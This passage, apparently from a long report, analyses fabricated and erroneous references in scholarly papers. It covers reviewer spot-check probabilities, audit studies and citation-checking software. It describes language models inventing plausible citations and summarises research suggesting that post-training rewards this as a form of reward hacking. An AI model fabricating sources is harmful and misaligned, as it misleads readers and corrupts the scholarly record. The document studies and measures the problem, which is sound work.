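With several bad references, it is easier to start from the chance of missing them all. If two of the 40 are bad, the reviewer's first pick is good with probability 38/40. If it was good, the next pick is good with probability 37/39, then 36/38, then 35/37. Multiplied together, these give an 81% chance of seeing only good references, and so a 19% chance of finding at least one bad one. For *n* references, of which *m* are bad and *k* are checked, the general formula is

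*P*(at least one found) = 1 − *C*(*n* − *m*, *k*) / *C*(*n*, *k*),

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If three reviewers choose their four references independently, the chance that all three miss is the cube of the chance that one does. For one bad reference that is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one reviewer finds it. For two bad references the chance is 47%.

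| Bad references among 40 | One reviewer checks 4 | Three reviewers check 4 each | One reviewer checks 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 19% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 | 28% | 62% | 59% |
| 7 | 55% | 91% | 89% |

At the error rates Baethge and Jergas report, a medical paper that quotes each of its 40 references once would have about three that give no support to the claim and about seven that are wrong in some way. The rows for three and seven bad references roughly match these two counts. If three reviewers each actually checked four random references against the sources, they would find a mistake in most medical papers. At about three minutes per support check, this would take each reviewer about 12 minutes.

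A single bad reference is much harder to find. If no two of the three reviewers checked the same reference, their chance of finding it would rise only from 27% to 30%. A lone reviewer would have to check 20 of the 40 references for a 50% chance, and 38 for a 95% chance. Fabricated references often occur alone. Nearly nine in ten of the affected papers that Xu and colleagues found had just one untraceable or garbled reference.

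The table also assumes that a reviewer always recognizes a bad reference after looking it up. This is nearly true when a persistent reviewer checks whether a reference exists, but less true when checking whether it supports the claim. A reviewer who recognizes unsupported claims 70% of the time would have a 7% chance of finding a single bad reference, not 10%.

Even when a spot check succeeds, most of the bad references may stay in the paper. A reviewer who checks four references in 40 will on average find a tenth of the bad ones, however many there are. The reviewer will find the rest only if the first discovery leads to a wider search. One reviewer described such a case in a comment on the Retraction Watch article. A manuscript cited a familiar paper for something the reviewer didn't remember reading in it. The reviewer checked that paper and then others, and found that it and ten more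 were not appropriate references, which undermined the manuscript's conclusions.

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents said they would mention a single incorrect citation, such as a wrong year, in their minor comments on a paper under review. If they found several incorrect or fake citations, 59.6% said they would reject the paper immediately, and the rest said they would ask for an explanation. A reviewer who checks only four references will rarely find several bad ones, so these stronger reactions would be rare.

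Spot checks might still make authors more careful. Another commenter at Retraction Watch used to check about a quarter of the citations in each manuscript, concentrating on websites, and would recommend rejection if more than two could not be found. One lead author complained that the team would have been more careful if they had known the reviewer would check. A one-in-four chance of discovery can deter authors when the penalty is rejection, but not if they have no suspicion that a reference is wrong, as when they trust one that a chatbot fabricated.

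### Why reviewers don't choose at random

The commenters at Crooked Timber and Retraction Watch mostly check claims that look odd to them. This can work much better than picking at random if the bad reference is attached to an odd claim, and much worse if it isn't. Suppose a reviewer is *w* times as likely, at each pick, to choose the one bad reference as any particular good one. The chance of missing it is 39/(39 + *w*) at the first pick, 38/(38 + *w*) at the second, and so on. If *w* is 5, because the claim is startling, four picks find the bad reference 39% of the time. If *w* is one-fifth, because the claim looks routine, four picks find it 2% of the time, and three reviewers together find it only 6% of the time.

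Even that 6% may be too high, since it holds only if the reviewers choose references independently. Reviewers from the same field tend to find the same claims surprising. If all three check the same four references, they do no better than one reviewer.

Two experiments show that reviewers' expectations affect what they notice. In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical methods but different results. The manuscript was about the effects of rewarding children, a contested topic in behavioral psychology. By accident, every version said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The mistake was noticed by 25% of the reviewers whose version had results that fitted their presumed theoretical views, compared with 71.4% of those whose version had the opposite results. The difference was statistically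 significant, though the two groups had only about 12 and 14 reviewers.

Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues found a similar effect among more than 200 reviewers for two orthopedic journals. Science News' *Journal bias* describes how they wrote two versions of a fictitious trial of antibiotics and planted the same five subtle errors in both. One version showed that a treatment worked better, and the other showed no clear difference. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. Both averages are low, but reviewers who were less pleased with the result seem to have read more closely.

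A reviewer is probably more likely to look up the source of an unwelcome claim than of one that everyone in the field believes. Fabricated references are especially likely to go unnoticed, because a language model tends to combine real authors, a familiar venue and a title that sounds right for the topic. Little about such a reference looks odd unless the reviewer knows the literature well enough to wonder why they have never heard of the paper.

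Reviewers are best placed to spot a misquotation when the work misquoted is their own, but articles seldom cite their reviewers. *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* looked at 37,332 open reviews and found that the article cited the reviewer's own work in only 13% of them. For most other references, a reviewer has to rely on memory of someone else's paper or go and read it.

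Checking the references that a paper's results depend on most makes more sense than checking the ones that look odd. A mathematician in the Crooked Timber discussion said that when a proof relies on a theorem from an earlier paper, the reviewer has a duty to check that the earlier paper contains the theorem and that the theorem applies. A wrong citation there can invalidate the whole proof. In most other fields it is harder to tell which references matter, and many errors are in background sections. A reviewer who checked only the references that the results depended on would have missed all three errors in Iesa's paper, which were in the background section.

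### Whether reviewers should check more

Reviewers have good reasons not to check everything. Peer review is almost universally unpaid, according to *The Peer Review Process* (Drozdz and Ladomery, 2024). *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in the BMJ training experiment spent on average a little under two hours on a paper. Checking 40 references at three minutes each would add two hours. Difficult cases take far longer. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to go through 2,530 references that their software had flagged.

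Many reviewers also think checking references is not their job. In that survey, 91.5% of all respondents said that authors are mainly responsible for the accuracy of their references, and only 3.2% named reviewers. One commenter at Retraction Watch objected to the article's remark that reviewers "didn't bother" to check the references, since reviewers can't vouch for every aspect of a paper.

Holding authors responsible for their references works only if someone finds the errors, and readers who find them often take no action. When Xu and colleagues asked respondents what they do about a suspicious or clearly fake reference in a published paper, 44.4% of the answers were to ignore it or to verify it privately and do nothing more. Reporting an error doesn't always get it corrected either. One reviewer at Retraction Watch had pointed out such errors to editors who did not insist on corrections.

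A better argument for light checking is that reviewers should spend their time on methods, which affect a paper's conclusions more than most references do. Schroter's reviewers missed about seven in ten major methodological errors, but it isn't clear that a few more minutes would have helped. Training didn't help them much, and a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see an error won't see it on a second reading. By contrast, almost any careful reader who checks a reference will learn something. Checking four references in twelve minutes would take about a tenth of the time of a typical review, which seems reasonable for a paper that relies heavily on its sources.

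Iesa's paper supports both sides. An existence check would have passed all three references, because the articles were real. If the paper had 40 references, two reviewers who each checked four at random against the sources would have had a 48% chance of finding at least one of the three. Reading the titles might have been faster, since an article on the medical tourism market is an odd source for data on what medical students think of their training. The wrong references alone might have led only to a correction. According to the publisher, they led to an investigation that uncovered the problems with the data, and the journal retracted the paper for both reasons. One case can't show how often a bad reference is a sign of something worse, but it weakens the argument that checking references takes time away from the research itself.

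Asking reviewers to do existence checks by hand makes little sense. The work needs no expertise, a random sample will usually miss a lone fabricated reference, and software can check the whole list in seconds. Reviewers' time is better spent on support checks, starting with the few sources on which the argument depends and adding a few picked at random from the rest. Without the random picks, reviewers would keep skipping the references that look fine.

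## How common fabricated references have become

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference that a language model fabricated. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on such interventions, and the other two have written papers with her. The volume number fits the year, the page numbers fit the volume, and the DOI begins like the journal's real ones.

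### Why models invent plausible works

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, each time picking a piece that is likely to follow the text so far. Without a search tool, it writes references the same way. If thousands of papers cite a work, its title and authors appear together so often in the training data that the most likely continuation is the true reference. For an obscure work, or one published after training ended, the most likely continuation is a mixture of familiar parts, like the reference to Schleider.

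Xu and colleagues put the same requests to 13 models repeatedly. For the most consistent model, 58% of the real references repeated ones it had already given, compared with 23% of the fabricated ones. The most frequent real references were to famous papers. The models did worst on recent works. Of the references they dated to 2000, 28% matched no real title, compared with 99% of those they dated to 2025.

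Obscurity explains why a model gets a reference wrong, but not why it gives one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, summarizes an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and testing reward confident guesses more than admissions of ignorance. A fabricated reference is especially likely to be rewarded because it looks real to anyone who doesn't check it.

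Naboulsi compared open models before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. In another experiment, asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. These results fit the idea that training rewards fabrication, but Naboulsi considers it unproven. The rise was no larger on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and a model that merely follows instructions would also produce more citations, real or fabricated, when asked for them.

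### How often models fabricate references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, to list references in 40 areas of computer science. Half of the 331,809 usable references matched no real title. The rate ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for a Tencent model, with GPT-5 at 51%. The prompt probably raised these rates, because it required an exact number of references and didn't allow an empty answer. For example, a model that could name only seven suitable papers would have to make up three to list ten.

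Newer models fabricate fewer references, at least when working from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers named a paper that was in none of the four databases searched. For the five models first released in 2026, the latest in May, the figure was 35.3%. Only 31.8% of those five models' answers were correct in every field. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the author list was still wrong about half the time, usually because the model added invented coauthors after a correct first author.

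Some of the improvement comes from models declining requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were to works that do not exist. All but one of the other models declined less than 3% of the time.

The share of references that can be verified depends as much on the task as on the model. Topaz and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek model that did best in the test by Xu and colleagues, and could verify only 45.4% of its references. A model asked for any papers in a field can list famous ones, but filling in a missing reference in a particular passage often requires an obscure one.

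The number of fabricated references per answer can rise even when the rate per reference falls. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on mathematics questions, again without internet access. The newer models cited so much more that fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs, several-fold in three of them. One suggested cause is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models keep citing even when they have no search tool.

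When models can search the web, they fabricate fewer whole works, and other errors make up a larger share of the total. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models invented content in 1.8% of the fields, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. The share of correct fields was 93% for well-known older papers and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. This test was easier than ordinary use because the models were told which paper to look for.

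When models have to find their own sources, they still invent some. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten search-enabled systems, mostly from 2025, and estimated that 3% to 13% of the web addresses the systems cited had never existed. It counted a dead address as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no record of it. The archive may have missed some real pages, so the true rates could be a little lower.

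In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested later systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At least 94% of the links from the leading companies' models worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Checking only that the sources existed would have missed most of the errors.

### An excess over the old error rate

Tests of models show only what authors might paste into a manuscript. To measure what they publish, Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). The rest were a random tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

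Software searched for each title in two large indexes and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then set aside non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% without a match. A search of Google Scholar found some of these, and Zhao and colleagues call the rest unmatched.

Many unmatched references are to real works that the indexes lack or whose titles the software garbled. In each collection, the unmatched rate stayed roughly level until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues took that level as the rate of ordinary failures and counted only the excess. If 10 in every 1,000 references went unmatched before 2023 and 14 did so later, they would attribute four in every 1,000 to language models, without having to identify which ones.

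By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began getting references from AI search and research assistants around then, having earlier used chatbots mainly for wording.

For August 2025, the excess was about 12,700 references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for the whole year, assuming that the trend continued to December. The total is less certain than it looks because nearly two-thirds of the August figure came from PubMed Central, where they had read only one paper in ten and apparently scaled up the result.

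The method also assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed level after 2022. If authors began to cite more works that the indexes cover poorly, or let a chatbot reword the titles of real papers, the excess would include references to real works. However, the excess was larger in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, with a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv's subfields. Zhao and colleagues think their estimates are, if anything, too low, because the matching allowed small differences and would miss a fabricated reference with a real title.

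Most affected papers have one or a few fabricated references among many real ones. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. A few careless authors with wholly invented bibliographies therefore can't account for the totals. Papers with only a few fabricated references are also the hardest case for a reviewer who checks four references out of 40.

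The affected papers tend to come from small teams and less experienced authors. Their last authors had published fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers, by 62% on arXiv and 27% in PubMed Central. A newcomer is less likely to notice an unfamiliar title in their own field. These authors also publish much more than they used to, and on arXiv their output relative to comparable authors nearly doubled by 2025.

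### What moderators and journals let through

Moderators at arXiv screen manuscripts before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025, 2.2% of the references in them were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references were in manuscripts it accepted. The moderators don't set out to check references, and probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany fabricated references.

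Journals have more time and expert reviewers, but when Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Journals in the top tenth by impact had clearly lower rates than those in the bottom tenth, but there was no steady trend in between.

The 85.3% figure leaves out preprints that editors rejected and no other journal accepted, so journals may catch more than 14.7% of fabricated references.

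Joe Shockman's company, Grounded AI, sells publishers software that flags suspicious references. He told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many in submissions as in published papers. The difference suggests that publishers stop many fabricated references, though probably more often by rejecting weak manuscripts than by correcting the reference lists of good ones.

### Other audits

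Several other teams have counted fabricated references, with very different results. The best-known count is in *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter in *The Lancet* that reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had a rate of 1 in 277. Three reviewers checked 500 of the results without knowing the software's verdict and put its precision at 91%, but its detection rate is unknown.

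Naddaf and Quill had Grounded AI's software rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, then checked the top 100 by hand. Sixty-five of those 100 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of all the publications ranked. If the same share of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications had such references, the total would be more than 110,000.

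*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examined papers from four computer science conferences. It reports that in 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two references that were probably fabricated.

| Source | Papers | What counts as fabricated | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million, four collections | Unmatched titles above the pre-2023 level | 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, August 2025 |
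| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million in PubMed Central | Titles in no database, among references with a PubMed identifier | 0.36% of papers, early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 from five publishers | Works that a hand search could not find, in the 100 most suspicious papers | 1.6% of papers, 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 at eight AI and security conferences | Untraceable works, plus some badly wrong titles | 1.61% of papers, 2025 |
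| *HalluCitation Matters* | 17,842 at computational linguistics conferences | Untraceable works, or at least two wrong key details | 2.59% of papers, 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education | References with fabricated information | 2.3% of papers at one 2026 conference |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Four AI and security conferences | Nonexistent works and largely wrong author lists | About 5% of papers with two or more, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 |

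Some of the differences are real. Computer scientists took up AI tools early, and Zhao and colleagues also found high rates in computer science. The rates are also rising fast enough to change noticeably within a few months. *HalluCitation Matters* found that the rate rose from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last conference of that year.

The units differ too. A typical arXiv paper in Zhao and colleagues' data has about 30 references, so a rate of 0.39% of references means roughly 12 fabricated references per 100 papers. If each were in a different paper, 12% of papers would contain one.

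Different definitions explain more of the disagreement. At USENIX Security, Xu and colleagues found only 11 papers with any untraceable or badly garbled reference in the six years to 2025. Russinovich and colleagues' rate of one in twenty would mean about 22 of the conference's 438 papers from 2025 alone, each with at least two fabricated references. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, while Russinovich and colleagues also counted references with a real title but a largely wrong author list. Models often produce such references, so the broader definition could easily add many papers.

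Counts also depend on how carefully someone checks the software's flags. When people searched for the 2,530 references that software had flagged for Xu and colleagues, 51% turned out to be real academic works and only 29% were invalid. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined the 939 of 5,514 references in AI survey papers that an automated check could not verify. It attributed 78.5% to text extraction errors and 16.4% to broken links. Only 5.1% appeared to name works that did not exist. Counting every flagged reference as fabricated would have given a fabrication rate of 17% instead of under 1%.

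Other choices make the counts too low. *HalluCitation Matters* screened only references that mentioned arXiv or a computational linguistics venue, so it would have missed a fabricated article in a psychology journal. Counts of invalid references can also include errors that chatbots didn't cause. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real paper, apparently because a website's "cite" button supplied it. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers in 2025, but the average from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before chatbots were common, was 0.89%. The increase was therefore only about 0.7 percentage points.

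### References without a PubMed identifier

The estimates that differ most come from two audits of PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there were fabricated. At 51 references per paper, the average in the papers that Topaz and colleagues studied, that rate would mean about 1,370 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues counted 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, about 27 times fewer.

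Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the PubMed database assigns to each article it lists. This excluded 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports. But a work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier either. Publishers or the archive, rather than authors, usually add these numbers by looking up each reference, and a lookup for a fabricated work should normally find nothing.

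The audit could therefore catch a fabricated reference only if it had an identifier that belonged to something else. In their later test of models, Topaz and colleagues describe the suspected fabrications as having invented titles and authors, and identifiers that lead to unrelated papers.

If fabrications were equally common among references with and without an identifier, including the missing 23% would raise the count by only 30%. For the exclusion to explain the whole 27-fold gap, the excluded references would have to contain 96% of all the fabrications. About one in 87 of them would be fabricated, compared with one in 7,700 of those with an identifier. A difference this large is easier to believe because having an identifier is strong evidence that a work exists.

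Other differences probably explain part of the gap. If a chatbot rewords a real paper's title, Zhao and colleagues may count the reference as fabricated, while Topaz and colleagues try to classify it as an ordinary error. But even if half of the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured came from such cases, the excluded references would still have to contain more than nine in ten of the fabrications. The software may also have missed many fabrications that had identifiers, but missing half of them would explain only a factor of two.

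Comparing papers instead of references gives a smaller gap. In 2025 Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in 0.22% of papers. Naddaf and Quill, who did not require an identifier, found them in 1.6%, about seven times the rate, but their sample covered all fields.

Someone could settle this by taking 1,000 of the excluded references from papers published in late 2025 and looking them up by hand. About 11 should be fabricated if the missing identifiers explain the whole gap, and probably none if fabrications are as rare there as among references with identifiers. Until someone does this, 1 in 277 is best treated as a minimum. The rise since 2023 is more reliable than the rate itself, provided that the share of fabrications with a stray identifier has not changed much.

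### What a reference list used to show

Fortune (2026) describes references as a way for authors to show they have read and engaged with earlier work. They were never good proof of reading, since Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that authors copied most references to famous physics papers from other papers' reference lists. But even to copy references, authors had to find relevant papers and go through their bibliographies. An author who knew nothing about a field would have struggled to assemble 40 plausible references.

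Suppose nine in ten authors who knew their field submitted a plausible reference list, and only three in ten of the others did. A plausible list would then have tripled the odds that its author knew the field. Once a chatbot lets nine in ten of the others produce one too, a plausible list no longer changes those odds.

This is true even if every reference is real. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers, like the fabricated ones, were more often to work by prolific and highly cited authors than the references in similar papers were. Models probably suggested many of the real references too. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools said they cite AI-suggested papers without reading them.

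### When checking is worth an author's time

An author who has taken references from a chatbot can check them or submit them as they are. Leaving aside any wish to be accurate for its own sake, checking pays if it costs less than the chance of being caught times the penalty. The chance of being caught has two parts: the chance *q* that the list contains a fabricated reference, and the chance *p* that somebody finds it. With *c* for the cost of checking and *L* for the penalty, the author should check if

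*c* < *q* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose that looking up 40 references by hand takes 40 minutes, that *q* is one in five, and that a reviewer checks four references at random, so that *p* is 10%. The chance of being caught is then 2%, so checking is worthwhile only if the penalty is equivalent to losing more than 33 hours of the author's time.

More submissions lower *p* unless reviewers' time grows with them. If reviewers can spend *R* hours in total on checking references, and *N* papers arrive with *n* references each, they can check *R*/(*N* × *t*) references per paper, where *t* is the time per check. The chance of finding a lone fabricated reference is therefore

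*p* = *R* / (*N* × *n* × *t*),

and doubling the number of papers halves it. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. If reviewers had enough time to check four references per paper in 2020 and no more time in total in 2025, they could check fewer than two per paper. The value of *p* would fall from 10% to 4.4%, and the penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would rise from 33 hours to 76.

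Conferences recruit more reviewers as they grow, so total reviewing time isn't fixed. But *HalluCitation Matters* reports that conferences have lowered the bar for reviewers, often assign them papers on unfamiliar topics, and penalize late reviews. The time reviewers spend on references may not keep up with submissions, even if total reviewing time does.

Even 76 hours is short compared with the months an author can lose if a paper is rejected. Fortune notes that, under long-standing academic norms, a single fabricated reference would in principle be grounds for rejection. Actual penalties are often much milder, especially after publication. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a NeurIPS statement that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.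 Some of those journals may not have had time to act, but the figure would give authors little reason to fear a penalty for not checking.

When a journal does correct a reference, the correction may take little more than an email. In January 2026 the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints as an article in *Nature*. The journal corrected the reference in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a chatbot had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting, although the authors had checked the suggestions they meant to use.

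Even a heavy penalty won't deter authors who trust a chatbot's references, because they think *q* is close to zero. Inexperienced authors, who produce more than their share of fabricated references, are probably the most likely to make this mistake. Warning them that chatbots fabricate references may therefore do more good than increasing the penalty.

Software changes the calculation more than either. Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about four cents each. If checking a list takes an author one minute instead of 40, a penalty equivalent to two hours of the author's time makes checking worthwhile even when *p* is only 4.4%. If a conference runs the software on every submission, *p* equals the software's detection rate and no longer falls as the number of submissions grows. But checking that references exist doesn't change *p* for quotation errors.

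## How software checks that a reference exists, and how often it is wrong

A paper at IJCAI 2021, an artificial intelligence conference, cites an article by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane under the title "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR". The article's real title is "Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning", plus a ten-word subtitle. The reference gives the right authors and conference, so a persistent reader can still find the article. CiteVerifier, the program that Xu and colleagues wrote for their study of conference papers, did not find the article and flagged the reference.

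### One reference, step by step

CiteVerifier starts with the PDF of the citing paper. A parser called GROBID locates the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, venue and year. If the parser fails, a language model extracts the same fields.

The program then searches for the title, trying the cheapest places first. It starts with a cache of titles it has already looked up, which saves money because many papers cite the same works. It then checks DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and Google Scholar. If neither has the title, it searches the open web, which may have technical reports or preprints too new for the databases. As a last resort, the language model rereads the raw reference in case the parser garbled the title, and the search starts over. CiteVerifier stops as soon as one step succeeds, so every step must have failed for the Kenny and Keane reference.

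A step succeeds if it finds a title close enough to the one in the reference. CiteVerifier measures closeness by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one title into the other. The usual way to convert this into a score is

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer title),

and CiteVerifier accepts a reference if its best score is above 0.9. Kenny and Keane's real title has 150 characters and the cited one has 42, so turning one into the other takes at least 108 edits. Even if the search had returned the right article, the score could not have been higher than 0.28.

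When Xu and colleagues tested the threshold, only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of references written by chatbots. The threshold allows more wrong letters in longer titles. "Attention Is All You Want" has four wrong letters compared with the real title, "Attention Is All You Need", so it scores 0.84 and is flagged. An 80-character title with four wrong letters would score 0.95 and pass.

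CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references. When people looked these up, 1,301 were real academic works, 490 were websites, blogs and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the 739 invalid references, 603 were to works nobody could trace, and 136, like Kenny and Keane's, were to real works but had seriously wrong details.

It is much less clear how many bad references CiteVerifier missed. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references that had passed and found nothing wrong, but with a sample that small, up to about 0.75% of the passed references could still be bad (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). In 2.2 million references that would be 16,500, more than twenty times the number CiteVerifier caught. Its detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 4% to nearly 100%.

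### Where the steps fail

Many false flags come from errors in extracting text from PDFs. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes titles that lost their spaces during extraction, producing strings like "ProbingClassifiersPromisesShortcomings" that no database search will match. İlter's software therefore set aside any reference in which spaces made up less than 10% of the characters, compared with 15% to 18% in ordinary English. Extraction also cut off the ends of at least 33 of the 154 DOIs that led nowhere, so the authors may have typed those 33 correctly.

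İlter's estimate that 78.5% of failures came from text extraction is less certain than it looks. İlter sorted the references by similarity score and assumed that any scoring between 25% and 50% were real works with garbled text, but a fabricated title that shares a few phrases with a real one could easily score in the same range.

Discarding garbled references can also discard fabricated ones. If 0.4% of the 2.2 million references that CiteVerifier checked scored 0.9 or lower, that would be about 8,800 references. Xu and colleagues arrived at 2,530 after removing extraction errors, so they probably discarded several thousand references, including any fabrications among them.

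Works that no database lists cause false flags at the next step, but a database can also list a work that may not exist. A paper at USENIX Security 2024 cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps". Google Scholar lists it only because other papers cite it. There is no PDF, and the volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect it is an internal or restricted document and counted it as untraceable. If several authors copied a fabricated reference, it could get an entry in the same way, and software that relied on the entry would accept it.

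Title searches can miss translated references because a work's titles in different languages share few letters. Xu and colleagues' list of invalid references that recur in several papers includes "Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matrix game", which seven papers cite. This appears to be the English title of a real 1962 article by the Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii. The seven references may have some other fault, but searching for the English title in an index that holds only the Russian one would find nothing. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, so the software would have to search by author or by journal and page.

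### Checking more than the title

Checking only the title misses references that pair a real title with invented coauthors, a common chatbot error. RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues used to check conference papers for about four cents each, also compares the author lists. It looks up each reference in several bibliographic databases, then searches the web for any it can't resolve. It counts a reference as fabricated if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong. It ignores a wrong year or venue, a preprint that has since appeared in a journal, and small variations in names, all of which were common before chatbots.

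*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter checker. A language model that can read images extracts the references from the page. The system looks for each one among the references it has already verified, then reads the top web results in full, and searches Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if those are inconclusive. A second language model compares the title, authors, venue, year and identifier with what the search found. The system labels a reference fake if any field doesn't match, although it allows for different ways of writing a name and the usual differences between a preprint and its published version.

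One shortcut may undermine this strictness. The memory accepts a reference without further checks if its numerical representation has a similarity score above 0.92 with that of a verified reference. A reference that is correct except for one wrong author could well score that high.

Shi and colleagues tested their system and several others on two sets of references. The first had 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. The second had 2,889 real references and 467 bad ones, all from actual manuscripts.

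| Checker | Detection rate, generated fakes | False-positive rate, same set | Detection rate, actual manuscripts | False-positive rate, same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

Shi and colleagues argue that their generated fakes are realistic, because GPTZero caught the same share of them as of the bad references from manuscripts. But that comparison leaves out real references, which GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of the time in the set with generated fakes and 47% of the time in the manuscript set. GPT-5.2's false alarms rose from none to nearly half of the real references. References in manuscripts are messier, with abbreviations and missing fields, and a checker used only on clean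 references may do much worse on them. CiteAudit's system still performed well on the manuscript set, though the same team built both the system and the test.

Users also can't be sure that a general-purpose model has searched for a reference before judging it. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots told to look a reference up did not reliably do so. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, with web search switched on, to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their audit. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. The search setting may not have activated each company's full tools. The low score also suggests that the references were unusually misleading, with some valid ones looking worse than the invalid ones.

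### A common test for checkers

Each of these teams tested its checker on different references, so their error rates are hard to compare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark meant to solve this problem, published in July 2026 and since revised. It has 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 are real, and nearly all of the real ones are to papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The other 1,490 contain errors of 14 types.

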